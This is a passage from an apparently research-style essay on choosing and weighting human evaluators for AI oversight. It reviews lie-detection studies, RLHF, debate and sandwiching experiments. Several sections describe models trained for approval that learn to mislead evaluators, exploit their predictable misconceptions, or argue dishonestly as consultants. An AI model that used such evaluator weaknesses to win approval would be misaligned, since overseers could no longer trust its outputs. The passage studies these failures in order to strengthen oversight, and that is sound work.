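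This calculation assumes that Ana's evidence is about equally weak on every question. Confidence is much more informative when a person knows some answers and not others. Under the earlier assumption about GPQA, experts from other fields knew the answers to about 12% of the questions and guessed the rest. Anyone who could tell which questions they knew could give verdicts on only those, and the verdicts would be reliable. But people often feel sure without good reason, as did the judges of AI articles in Russell and colleagues' study who were confident but performed near chance.

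Mazancieux and colleagues suggest that their tasks may all draw on a sense of how hard a question is. People can see when two circles hold similar numbers of dots, and they know that an obscure actor is harder to name than a famous one. Remembered word pairs offer fewer of these cues, which might explain why the correlation in efficiency was weakest between word memory and dots. A programmer may lack these cues in medicine, where a claim about a rare drug interaction can look as simple as one about the common cold. None of these experiments used AI outputs, so applying this idea to AI oversight remains a guess.

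### Weighting verdicts by confidence

AISI asks whether developers could improve alignment by giving more weight to confident judgments in training. Developers could discount the choices each evaluator was less sure of, or discount evaluators whose confidence is poorly calibrated. AISI presents both as research questions and reports no results.

Weighting verdicts within one evaluator is easier than weighting them across evaluators, because the developer doesn't have to decide whose confidence to trust more. If errors are independent, the best weight for a verdict is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the chance that it is right. That gives 1.39 for Ana's sure verdicts and 0.41 for her unsure ones, so a sure verdict should count about 3.4 times as much. For Ben the ratio is only 1.6. The developer still needs gold questions in the new domain to measure how often a sure verdict is right there.

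Efficiency seems a better criterion than calibration for choosing between evaluators, because developers can correct poor calibration afterwards. Raw confidence would be a bad substitute for either. Benwell and colleagues found that people who were more confident overall on one task tended to be more confident on the other, with a correlation of 0.52. Participants with more symptoms of compulsivity and intrusive thoughts were slightly less accurate on both tasks but more confident. Those with more symptoms of anxiety and depression were less confident but no less accurate. Weighting judgments by raw confidence would therefore shift influence from the second group to the first. Asking people how well they judge their own accuracy doesn't help either. *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false* found that such self-descriptions either failed to predict measured skill or predicted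 it in the wrong direction.

AISI also suggests pooling several people's answers, weighted by confidence. *Optimally interacting minds* (Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, 2010) reports an experiment of this kind, in which pairs of people looked for a faint visual target that appeared in one of two brief displays. Each person answered alone, and if the two disagreed, they talked until they agreed on an answer. Pairs with similar ability did better than their better member, even without finding out which answers were right, but pairs with very different abilities did worse than their better member.

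A simple model explains both results. Each person reports how strong their evidence feels relative to their own usual level of noise, and the pair adds up the two reports. If the members' sensitivities are $s_1$ and $s_2$, with $s_1$ the larger, the pair's sensitivity is

$$s_{\text{pair}} = \frac{s_1+s_2}{\sqrt2}$$

This is higher than $s_1$ only if $s_2$ is more than about 0.41 times $s_1$. Sensitivities of 1.0 and 0.7 combine to 1.20, but 1.0 and 0.2 combine to only 0.85. The second pair does worse than its better member alone because a strong hunch from the weaker member counts as much as one from the stronger. *Haptic communication optimises joint decisions and affords implicit confidence sharing* confirmed the prediction with pairs who communicated by touch, although only five pairs fell below the threshold.

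Two people may not need to talk to combine their judgments. Koriat (2012) took the more confident answer from each pair, and in one study this beat the pair's better member in 18 of 19 cases, according to The Psychologist. But *Does interaction matter?* found that this shortcut works as well as discussion only when the two people are about equally reliable. When they aren't, discussion works better, because people take into account how credible the other person's confidence is. A company that pairs a programmer with a physician to judge medical answers should therefore find out how accurate each of them is in medicine before comparing their confidence.

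### Confident shared errors

Pooling judgments by confidence fails when most people make the same mistake. Koriat (2015), in *When Two Heads Are Better Than One*, argues that people's confidence in an answer to a two-choice question tracks how popular that answer is, not whether it is correct. The right answer therefore attracts more confidence when most people get the question right, but the wrong answer does when most get it wrong, and following the more confident person then reduces accuracy.

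The same thing could happen in RLHF. Suppose 60% of evaluators confidently prefer the worse of two medical answers because it is fluent. The other 40% suspect a problem with it and choose the better answer, but are unsure. If all verdicts count equally, the reward model scores the better answer 0.4 points below the worse one. If confident verdicts count 3.4 times as much as unsure ones, the gap grows to 1.6 points, and training pushes the language model harder towards the worse answer.

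If only 5% of the test questions are misleading, evaluators can have a high efficiency score overall and still be confidently wrong about all of those questions. A company could add gold questions that most evaluators get wrong and check confidence on them separately, but only for misconceptions it already knows about. On an open research question, strong and unanimous confidence could come from knowledge or from a mistake that everyone shares.

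## Detecting deception and answers trained to persuade

People differ at least somewhat in most of the abilities discussed so far, so a company can hope to find people who are better at them. Telling lies from truths may be an exception. Psychologists usually study this ability by recording people who are lying or telling the truth and asking judges which statements are lies. They call the person in the recording the *sender* and each recorded statement a *message*.

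*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined studies with 24,483 judges, who evaluated strangers in real time without special training or aids. The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognized 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths, so they mistook 39% of the truths for lies. That corresponds to a sensitivity ($d'$) of about 0.20, a fifth of the lenient evaluator's in the earlier example.

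### Separating skill from luck

A low average doesn't rule out a few excellent judges, but luck could explain the whole spread in scores on these short tests. Bond and DePaulo report that average accuracy was about 0.4 standard deviations above chance, measured against the differences between judges. Since the average was 4 percentage points above chance, judges' scores must have had an SD of roughly 10 points, which makes some judges look very good. If everyone has a 54% chance of being right about each of 24 messages, luck alone will also give their scores an SD of about 10 points.

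In 2008, Bond and DePaulo analyzed 247 samples to find out how much of the spread in judges' accuracy was real. After subtracting the variance due to luck, they found that judges' ability had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point, and they called these differences "minute". Judges differed much more in how often they believed people. According to *It's the deceiver, not the receiver* (Law, Jackson and colleagues, 2018), the 2008 analysis put the reliability of accuracy scores at 0.22 or lower, and the reliability of the tendency to answer "truth" as high as 0.75.

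These figures aren't fully consistent. If scores have an SD of 10 points and a reliability of 0.22, the true SD would be nearly 5 points, not less than one. If the smaller figure is right, screening is almost useless. For example, if a company played 24 messages to 200 applicants and kept the best 20, those 20 would average about 72% on the test but about 54% on the job.

Law and colleagues suspected that judges might differ more in ability if they couldn't understand the words and had to rely on voice and expression. They had English-speaking students judge people speaking German, and tested German speakers on a similar task. They found no meaningful differences in ability within either group. However, the English speakers judged only 12 people. A score based on 12 verdicts has an SD of about 14 points from luck alone, so the test could easily miss a true spread of 5 points.

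### The case for hidden experts

The psychologist Maureen O'Sullivan argued that Bond and DePaulo's analysis hid real experts because it relied heavily on student judges and low-stakes lies. There is some evidence that such experts exist. In *A Few Can Catch a Liar*, two law-enforcement groups and a select group of clinical psychologists were highly accurate at judging whether people were lying about their opinions. In *Deception Detection Expertise*, Gary Bond (2008) showed students and law-enforcement staff videotaped statements by paroled felons. He identified two experts, both correctional officers, who were more than 80% accurate in their first assessment.

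The analysis that Bond and DePaulo (2008) defended in a published reply partly answers the objection. As Law and colleagues summarize it, the lack of differences held regardless of how experienced the judges were and whether senders had a reason to lie well, such as a prize for succeeding. But a prize is a much weaker motive than avoiding prison. O'Sullivan, Frank and colleagues (2009), in *Police lie detection accuracy*, reviewed 23 studies of police officers and argued that experiments often use lies unlike those the police see at work.

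They may be right that high-stakes lies are easier to spot, but that would not mean there are hidden experts. Average accuracy on those lies would be higher even if individual officers differed very little. *The Number of Senders and Total Judgments Matter More Than Sample Size* also reports that results far from the usual 54% occur only in smaller experiments, as we would expect if many of those results were flukes.

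Bond and DePaulo's result is still compatible with the existence of a few experts. If one person in 1,000 is right 85% of the time and everyone else 54% of the time, the standard deviation of true accuracy is just under one percentage point. That expert would be hard to identify. On a 20-message test, about four of the other 999 people would get at least 17 right by luck, and the expert would have only about a 65% chance of doing so. A company would have to retest the high scorers to find out whether any of them was an expert.

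### Judges, senders and messages

In many experiments, researchers can't tell whether a lie was easy to spot because of the person telling it or because of that particular lie. Volz, Reinhard and Müller (2023) separated the two in *Is It the Judge, the Sender, or Just the Individual Message?* by using several messages from each sender. They analyzed more than 45,000 judgments.

| Source of variation | Share of the variance |
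|---|---|
| Accuracy: differences between messages | 21% |
| Accuracy: differences between judges | less than 0.01% |
| Answering "lie" or "truth": differences between judges | 12% |
| Confidence: differences between judges | 46% |

Who sent a message made no detectable difference to how accurately people judged it once Volz and colleagues accounted for differences between individual messages. Most of the variation between messages came from whether the message was true, probably because judges lean towards believing people and so are right about truths more often than about lies.

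Even if judges differed in skill, those differences would explain only a small share of the variance in single verdicts, because whether a single verdict is correct is mostly luck. In the earlier worked example, where average accuracy was 70% and the true SD was 5 points, they would explain only 1.2%. The 0.01% share for judges is far smaller, and at an accuracy of 54% it corresponds to a true SD of about half a percentage point. By the same calculation, the 12% for lie-or-truth answers corresponds to an SD of about 17 points in how often a judge answers "lie".

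If this estimate is right, Premise 1 (that evaluators differ in true accuracy) nearly fails for this kind of judgment, and Premise 2 hardly matters because there is almost no skill to carry over. Choosing judges by their confidence would work particularly badly, since confidence varies greatly among judges whose accuracy is almost the same.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Most AI oversight is easier to do well than judging a stranger's honesty, because an evaluator can reread an AI's answer, run its code or open the sources it cites. The judges in the lie-detection studies couldn't look anything up or ask for evidence. Facts also help in detecting human lies, and Law and colleagues cite research in which methods based on what people said reached 71% accuracy.

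In *EduPanel (2026)*, experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. This corresponds to a sensitivity of about 1.1, more than five times the figure for lies. They caught 29% of two-point errors on the rating scale and 55% of four-point errors. But noticing an error didn't always help them respond to it. They revised 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right.

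People who can check an answer can clearly be more accurate than people judging whether strangers are lying, though the tasks are too different to compare precisely. Their accuracy may also vary more from person to person, because checking depends on knowledge and diligence. Studies of lie detection are therefore weak evidence that all evaluators are equally good at finding bugs.

The comparison is closer when an evaluator has nothing to check, such as when an auditor asks an AI agent why it deleted a file and has only its explanation to go on. The auditor may then do little better than someone judging whether a stranger is lying, and switching to a supposedly more perceptive auditor may not help. Giving auditors a record of what the agent did would probably help more.

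### Evaluators before and after training

None of the liars in these studies had learned from thousands of earlier verdicts which lies people believe. Training for approval could teach a model something like this, and according to Premise 4, the best evaluators keep their lead even then.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well people judged a model's outputs from before and after its RLHF training. On the reading task, 35 people saw a question about a long passage, two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. On the programming task, 10 students experienced in Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. Neither group knew which version of the model had produced an output.

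The researchers trained the reading model separately with two reward models, one based on people's verdicts on the same kind of answer and the other on general preferences between chatbot replies. They trained the programming model to pass two simple tests, as a substitute for the checks people tended to make.

| Task and training signal | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
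|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on the same task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved the trained models' outputs 6 to 14 points more often, although the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. In the first reading experiment, people did worse than chance at choosing between the two answers.

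Carelessness doesn't explain the change. People used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model was trained, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. Their confidence was also little help in identifying wrong answers. On the reading task, they approved more wrong answers with complete confidence after the model was trained, though Wen and colleagues advise caution about this result because the payment scheme discouraged people from answering "unsure".

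The evaluators had also passed a test much like the one the imagined company uses. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues had 45 people judge ten practice outputs and kept 35, dropping those with very low accuracy, especially those who simply agreed with the model. They kept 10 of 20 programmers, dropping those who were cheating or very careless. Passing the test did not prevent the later rise in errors. But we can't tell whether the people who failed would have done worse, because there are no results for them.

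### Were some evaluators more resistant?

After the model was trained, error rates rose for 71% and 76% of evaluators in the two reading experiments and for 90% in the programming experiment. The remaining evaluators were not necessarily harder to mislead.

The tests were probably too short to show that some readers were more resistant than others. If one person judged each output, each reader saw only about seven answers from each version of the model. Suppose training raised every reader's true error rate by 16 points, the average increase in the first experiment. Luck would still make at least a quarter of readers appear to stay the same or improve, which is close to the observed 29%.

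Wen and colleagues say they did not study evaluators of differing ability. Their experiment shows only that average accuracy can fall sharply, which could happen whether or not the evaluators' ranking by accuracy stayed the same. To test Premise 4, researchers would need to check whether the people who were most accurate before the model's training were also the most accurate after it. They would need enough verdicts from each person to measure accuracy both times.

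### A dispute over the training

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examine the code behind the experiment and argue that flaws in the training probably inflated the effect. In the reading task, the reward models did not receive the passage, so they could not check whether an answer was true. The model being trained received an extract too short to answer 86–88% of the questions, so it could hardly learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound correct.

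When the critics repeated the training that used general preferences, with full passages and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% instead of staying flat. They didn't repeat the human study, the other reading experiment or the full programming experiment. Some of the programming problems had also been cut short. The critics write in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted online, that they would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect there. Wen's team replies in the same post that many companies also shorten their training texts, and that real evaluators don't have time to check long documents.

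The critique convincingly challenges the reading experiments as evidence of what ordinary training does. When correct answers earn approval, training puts much less pressure on a model to win approval in other ways. Wen and colleagues' own results support this, since the model misled people far less when they rewarded it for true correctness. But the critique doesn't change the finding that capable people who had passed a screening test made many more mistakes when they evaluated outputs selected for approval more than for truth. On open research questions, where developers can't reward correctness directly, evaluators might face such outputs even if the training has no bugs.

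### Why an ordinary test may choose the wrong people

A test on ordinary outputs can favor the wrong evaluator because training for approval changes which mistakes are common. Suppose the flaws in a model's outputs come in several types. If type $j$ makes up a share $w_j$ of all flaws and evaluators catch a share $c_j$ of them, then among the flawed outputs that they approve, type $j$ makes up a share

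$$w'_j = \frac{w_j(1-c_j)}{\sum_k w_k(1-c_k)}$$

If 80% of flaws are obvious, and evaluators catch 90% of the obvious flaws but only 20% of the subtle ones, obvious flaws will make up a third of the flaws they miss. After a second round with the same catch rates, obvious flaws will make up about 6% of those remaining.

Now compare two evaluators. Cleo catches 95% of obvious flaws and 10% of subtle ones, while Dan catches 80% and 50%.

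| Flawed outputs | Share with subtle flaws | Caught by Cleo | Caught by Dan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20% | 78% | 74% |
| Approved once | 67% | 38% | 60% |
| Approved twice | 94% | 15% | 52% |

A company that tested Cleo and Dan on ordinary outputs would prefer Cleo, who would then do much worse than Dan at the real job. This is because the job depends mostly on catching subtle flaws, while the test mostly measured how well they catch obvious ones. The subject is the same in both, and neither evaluator has lost any skill.

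If people who are good at catching obvious flaws are usually good at catching subtle ones too, an ordinary test will still identify the better evaluators fairly well. If Cleo caught 60% of the subtle flaws, Cleo would stay ahead of Dan in every row. The calculation also treats training as a filter on finished outputs, whereas reinforcement learning changes what a model tends to produce. The effect should be in the same direction, because in both cases the flaws that evaluators miss become a larger share of those that remain.

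### Predictable mistakes

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge (2026)* examines the extreme case of an AI system that has learned to earn as much approval as possible. An evaluator makes *learnable mistakes* if the system's best guess about what is true sometimes differs from its best guess about what the evaluator will believe. The paper proves, under its assumptions, that if the evaluator makes such mistakes, a sufficiently capable system rewarded for matching the evaluator will give the answer the evaluator expects instead of the true one.

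The number of mistakes an evaluator makes can therefore matter less than how predictable they are. Suppose one evaluator is wrong about 20% of yes/no questions, at random, and another is wrong about only 5%, but always because of the same misconception. The first evaluator approves the true answer 80% of the time, so a system trained to win approval does best by always telling the truth. With the second, the system does best by giving the false answer to the 5% of questions that involve the misconception. Yet the second evaluator would score higher on a test with gold questions, 95% to 80%. Real systems only approximately maximize approval, but the example shows how choosing the evaluator with the better score could lead to a less truthful model.

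Evaluators whose verdicts weren't used in training might catch some of the surviving errors, if they don't share the same blind spots. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home (2026)* studied this with AI judges. When one judge rejected a right answer, most of the other judges also rejected it in 61–88% of cases. When one judge accepted a right answer, most of the others rejected it in only 16–36% of cases. Replacing one of these judges with another would therefore have left many blind spots in place. Human evaluators may be more varied, or they may share misconceptions of their own.

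Making the judges stricter also led models to withhold correct answers. At the default setting, models learned 7 to 19 wrong answers per 100 training questions because the judge had rewarded them. With stricter judges, this fell to about one, but for every 100 new questions, the models withheld 20 to 44 answers they could have given correctly. A company that tells its human evaluators to reject anything doubtful could face a similar trade-off, since people who can't tell good answers from bad ones will reject many good ones too.

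## What oversight experiments show about human judges

Since 2022, several teams have tested scalable oversight protocols with human judges, using questions with known answers. They mostly wanted to know whether a protocol raises average accuracy. Almost none had the same people judge many questions in each of several domains, which is necessary to test whether a judge's accuracy carries over from one domain to another.

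### Chatting with an unreliable assistant

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) tests the simplest protocol, in which people question an AI model however they like. It uses a design called *sandwiching*, in which the model does better than the participants but worse than experts. The participants try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the researchers check those answers against an answer key.

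Five people answered questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many school and professional subjects. Another five answered QuALITY questions about short stories, with five minutes per question, which was too little time to read the story. Each person answered 100 four-option questions with the model and then 100 others alone.

| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
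| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

With the model's help, people were much more accurate and beat the model alone by about 10 points. Participants described cross-examining the model carefully, for example by resetting the conversation and asking about each option separately to see whether its answers conflicted.

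In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the conversations and found that participants had sent an average of 4.5 messages before right answers and 5.6 before wrong ones. In a replication by the original team, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest, which would make the exam results less impressive. The pattern doesn't prove this, because people also ask more about hard questions.

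A rough calculation supports their explanation. If people working alone guessed whenever they didn't know the answer to an exam question, their accuracy of 57.2% means that they knew about 43% of the answers. If they kept those answers and adopted the model's answer to everything else, where the model was also right 57.2% of the time, they would score 75.6%, almost exactly their actual score. Questions that people can't answer are probably harder for the model too, so the conversations may still have added something. For the stories, the same calculation gives 72.0%, clearly below the actual 76.8%. Recchia and colleagues also found no link between the length of a conversation and accuracy there. Participants could check what the model told them by asking it for a quotation and finding it in the story.

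With this strategy, the advantage of the person and model together over the model alone is

$$k\,(1 - m_k)$$

where $m_k$ is the model's accuracy on the questions the person knows. With $k$ at 43% and $m_k$ at 57%, the advantage is 18 points. If the model were right about 98% of the things the person knows, it would be less than 1 point. Human knowledge therefore adds less as models improve. It also adds different amounts in different subjects, since someone who knows history but no law can correct the model's history and has to take its legal answers on trust.

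The best evidence about individual judges comes from two people whom Bowman and colleagues excluded from their results because sandwiching needs participants who know less than the model. Working alone, one scored 84% on the exam questions, where the rest of the group averaged 57%. The other, also working alone, scored 89% on the stories, where the rest of that group averaged 49%. Luck can't explain gaps of 27 and 40 points, because on 100 questions it gives scores a standard deviation of about 5 points.

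Premise 1, that evaluators differ in true accuracy, clearly held for these tasks. The researchers couldn't fully rule out cheating, but they thought that one of the two was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading. Neither talent would obviously help with the other task. But nobody did both tasks, so the experiment can't show whether the trivia expert would have been good with stories.

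### Overruling a model that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues then ran two studies of their own, with questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language that hardly anyone speaks. They chose these subjects so that participants would know few of the answers.

In Study 1, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, one from each domain. For each question, they gave their own answer, chatted with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and then answered again. The researchers had selected the questions so that the model, when asked directly, was right about exactly three of each person's four questions. Participants knew only that the model was right most of the time. Half of them also read two arguments by the model, one for each answer, before the conversation.

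Accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, but accepting the model's answer every time would have given people 75%. Those who had read both arguments scored 73% and those who hadn't scored 69%, but Recchia and colleagues found no significant overall benefit from the arguments. In an exploratory analysis, people who had read them were more accurate when the model was wrong, which is when oversight matters most. They also moved less towards the model's answer in general. The chance of a £6 bonus made no detectable difference.

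Each of the 192 participants faced one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of them (37.5%) answered it correctly. Their overall accuracy implies that they rejected about 18% of the model's right answers. Because right answers were three times as common as wrong ones, these rejections lowered accuracy by 13 percentage points while the corrections raised it by only 9, which left participants less accurate than the model.

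Suppose a judge rejects a share $w$ of the model's wrong answers and a share $r$ of its right ones, and the model is right with probability $m$. On two-choice questions, the judge's verdicts beat the model's own answers only if

$$\frac{w}{r} > \frac{m}{1-m}$$

To improve the answers of a model that is right 75% of the time, a judge has to reject wrong answers more than three times as often as right ones. The participants rejected wrong answers about twice as often. For a model that is right 95% of the time, the ratio has to exceed 19. A judge can therefore improve a model's answers in a subject where the model is weak and make them worse where it is strong, even if the judge is equally good at telling right from wrong in both.

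Even the 72 corrections overstate how well people caught errors. In 20 of them, the model switched to arguing for the right answer during the conversation. In 40, the participant drew out a contradiction, pieced together the answer from several replies, or both. The other 12 involved slips, outside help, prior knowledge or no useful information. By this count, people detected an error through questioning in about 21% of the cases that contained one. Looking for contradictions would also work poorly against a model that lies consistently.

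Study 1 had only one question per domain, too few to measure whether accuracy carries over between domains. If judges' true accuracy had a standard deviation of 5 points and correlated at 0.40 between domains, their correct answers in two domains would correlate at only about 0.005. Participants' scores correlated at 0.25 with a test of numeracy and at 0.15 with a test of formal logic, which may reflect general ability. But if the true standard deviation were 5 points, even a perfect measure of accuracy would correlate at less than about 0.25 with a four-question score, because chance affects such a short test so much. Either judges' accuracy varies by more than 5 points, or the numeracy correlation is partly due to chance. Neither test significantly predicted performance in the fuller models. Inattention could also explain some of the correlation, since inattentive people would do badly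 on both the tests and the questions.

### Research with and without the model's answer

Study 2 gave people more time and access to the web. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, 12 per domain, over several weeks. For each question, participants estimated how likely each answer was to be right, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, revised their estimates, researched the question online for about 20 minutes, and then gave final estimates. They could not use other AI systems. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. Half the participants also saw six questions, written by GPT-4, that might help them check its answer.

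The guidance didn't help. People who received it were right 73% of the time, and those who didn't were right 74% of the time. In the first wave of 67 people, those with guidance did slightly but significantly worse. In the second wave, which offered $15 for each correct answer, the two groups did equally well. The guidance may have been the problem. Experts reviewed it for the questions GPT-4 had got wrong and thought only about 40% of the suggestions would lead a non-expert in a helpful direction.

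Online research made people, including those offered the $15 incentive, more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to seek and favor evidence for what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains several true statements, and confirming some of them may make a participant trust the conclusion more. So an evaluator's extra research and growing confidence are weak evidence that they checked the answer well.

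Ten more people did the same research without seeing any AI answers. Their average score was almost the same as the others', but their scores varied much more.

| Group | People | Average accuracy | SD between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI answer | 10 | 73% | 12 points |
| GPT-4's answer | 106 in both groups with AI | 74% | 4 points |
| GPT-4's answer and research guidance | (as above) | 73% | 6 points |

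On 48 questions, luck alone would give scores a standard deviation of about 6 points if people made their mistakes independently. Scores in the groups with GPT-4's answer varied no more than that, and scores in the group without guidance varied less, as we would expect if its members mostly adopted the same answers. Anyone who always followed GPT-4 would have scored 75%. In the group without AI, subtracting the variance due to luck leaves a true standard deviation of about 10 points, but because the group had only ten people, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 21.

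Two of those ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers. Two others scored 50% and 58%, lower than nearly all of the 106. Showing people the model's answer may have raised the weakest judges' scores and lowered the strongest judges' scores. The researchers recruited the ten separately instead of assigning people at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. But if the pattern is real, a company that shows its evaluators the model's answer first could lose much of the benefit of choosing good ones. It would also struggle to identify the good ones, because all the evaluators' test scores would be nearly the same.

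Study 2 comes closest of these experiments to testing transfer, because the same people judged four domains. Recchia and colleagues did not report whether the people who did best on law also did best on surgery. Their main statistical model includes a term for each participant's overall performance but none for performance in a particular domain, so it can't separate general skill from domain-specific skill. In this model, medical or legal experience had no significant benefit, but the test covered all 48 questions, and medical experience could be expected to help with only the 12 on surgery.

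Even the individual answers might not settle the question. With 12 questions per domain and a true standard deviation of 5 points, a true correlation of 0.40 would appear as about 0.05. Averaging over the six pairs of domains would leave an uncertainty nearly as large as the estimate. (At least one participant also delegated the work to someone else, so a few scores may not belong to the person named on them.)

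### Debates about stories the judge can't read

The most favorable results for debate come from experiments in which the debaters could read a story and the judge could not. The judge's disadvantage was a lack of information, which the debaters could supply by quoting the story. Quoting a passage also proved that it existed.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* used human debaters, most of them from the New York University debate team. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates, compared with 74% of 96 consultancies, in which the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, there was no detectable difference in judges' accuracy between debate (78%) and consultancy (80%).

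The judges' accuracy depended heavily on who was trying to mislead them. Dishonest human consultants succeeded 40% of the time and GPT-4 only 13%, apparently because its deception was clumsy enough for judges to notice. A company that tested its judges against GPT-4 would have overestimated their accuracy against the human consultants.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used AI debaters and similar questions. Human judges were 88% accurate with debate and 78% with consultancy, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. The debaters generated 16 versions of an argument and used the one that another model rated most persuasive. In tests with AI judges, more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. This is encouraging for Premise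 4, that good evaluators keep their lead when a model has learned to win approval, because it suggests that pressure to persuade can help judges find the truth when the model has an opponent. But choosing the best of 16 arguments is much weaker pressure than training, and the result is about average accuracy, not which judges do best.

In the New York experiment, the best two judges were right in all 36 human debates they judged between them, and everyone in the top half was right at least 90% of the time. Luck may account for part of this. If nine people each judged 17 debates and had an 84% chance of being right in each, there would be about an 8% chance that at least two of them had perfect records. So the judges probably differed in skill, but the evidence is modest.

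Before the main experiment, Khan and colleagues trained 30 people as judges and kept 21, based on how often they agreed with one another and how well they explained their verdicts. They deliberately didn't use the correct answers to choose judges, because a company overseeing AI on open questions wouldn't have them. However, selecting for agreement can favor people who share a mistake. The final group may also be more alike than an ordinary pool, which would make any differences in skill harder to find.

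Every question in both experiments was about a science fiction story, so neither can show how well the judges would do in another domain. The New York team's analysis of wrong verdicts gives some idea of what might carry over to other domains. There were about 25 wrong verdicts in debates and about as many in consultancies, and many had more than one cause.

| Cause | Share of wrong verdicts in debates | Share in consultancies |
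|---|---|---|
| Judge overlooked a clear argument by the honest side | 38% | 20% |
| Dishonest side appealed to a false intuition | 29% | 24% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| Honest side failed to use important evidence | 46% | 20% |
| Judge couldn't get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | – | 52% |

Overlooking a clear argument and stopping too early are failures of care, which could happen in any subject. If such failures cause a large share of the mistakes in debates, careful judges may keep their advantage when the subject changes. False intuitions are more likely to be specific to a subject. In consultancy, the most common problem was drawing out the evidence, and a judge who knows medicine knows much better what to ask a dishonest medical consultant than one who doesn't. Accuracy may therefore generalize better in debate than in consultancy, as Irving and Askell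 hoped. To test this, the same judges would have to use both protocols in several domains.

### One debate per person

Carro and colleagues tested debate without giving the debaters any document hidden from the judges. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological topics, such as quantum computers, images of black holes and supersonic aircraft. They collected 507 judgments from people recruited online, who each took part in one of five conditions. In the basic debate condition, participants chose between two statements, read three rounds of argument between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

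| Condition | People | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, then a question on a related subtopic | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% |

The improvement with debate was statistically significant ($p = 0.028$ after correcting for multiple tests), but the debate group happened to start well below 50%. Its final accuracy was 57.6% among 92 people, with a 95% interval from about 47% to 68%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. The final scores in debate and consultancy differed by 9 points, with an interval from about −6 to 24.

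Data on who changed their minds provide more convincing evidence. Among people who started with the wrong answer, 35% switched after the debate, compared with 11% of those who started with the right one. If debate had merely confused people, both groups would have switched at about the same rate, as they did in consultancy, where 41% of those who started wrong and 44% of those who started right switched. Debate therefore seems to have helped people tell which side was right, though most of those who started with the wrong answer kept it.

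The third condition tested whether participants could use what they learned from a debate to answer a related question, which is different from testing whether their accuracy generalizes. Participants read a debate about one subtopic, then answered a question about another subtopic of the same topic. For example, someone might read a debate about whether the United States restricted an existing market for supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, then answer a question about whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight. The debaters had to argue consistently with a general position, either that supersonic aircraft exist or that they don't, so a reader who learned that they exist could use that fact to answer the second question too.

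If this works, a corrected belief has spread to a related question. That wouldn't show that someone who judges a debate about aircraft well will also judge one about black holes well. Even whether the belief spread is uncertain, since the final 58.4% did not differ significantly from chance ($p = 1.0$ after correction). Carro and colleagues take the similar final scores in the two debate conditions as a sign that the benefit transfers, but the interval for the difference between those scores runs from −15 to +13 points.

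The experiment couldn't have measured individual ability, because each person judged only one debate. With one verdict per person, a group in which everyone has a 58% chance of being right would produce the same results as a group in which 58% of people are always right and the rest are always wrong. Testing judges would be very useful in the second group but pointless in the first. Using a different person for each debate ensures that no verdict depends on what someone learned from an earlier debate, but it makes Premises 1 and 2 untestable.

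Carro and colleagues also combined the verdicts of people who had read the same debate, in 72 groups of three. The majority answer was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When votes were weighted by each person's stated confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, which is only two more correct groups after the debate than with unweighted votes. Single judges in a similar pool were right 61.3% of the time after the debate, so most of the improvement seems to come from the debate and not from the voting. Talking in small groups after reading the debate did not measurably improve people's accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

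Judges' confidence was informative after a debate. In the same pool of single judges, those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time. After consultancy, where only one side speaks, average confidence had risen from 57 to 73 while accuracy had fallen slightly. A company that learns from debates how far to trust a confident judge therefore can't assume that the same rule works after consultancy.

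### Is working with an AI a separate skill?

If evaluators will use an AI assistant, a test without one may choose the wrong people. An extension of the Rasch model separates the two abilities. In log-odds, a person's chance of answering question $i$ correctly is

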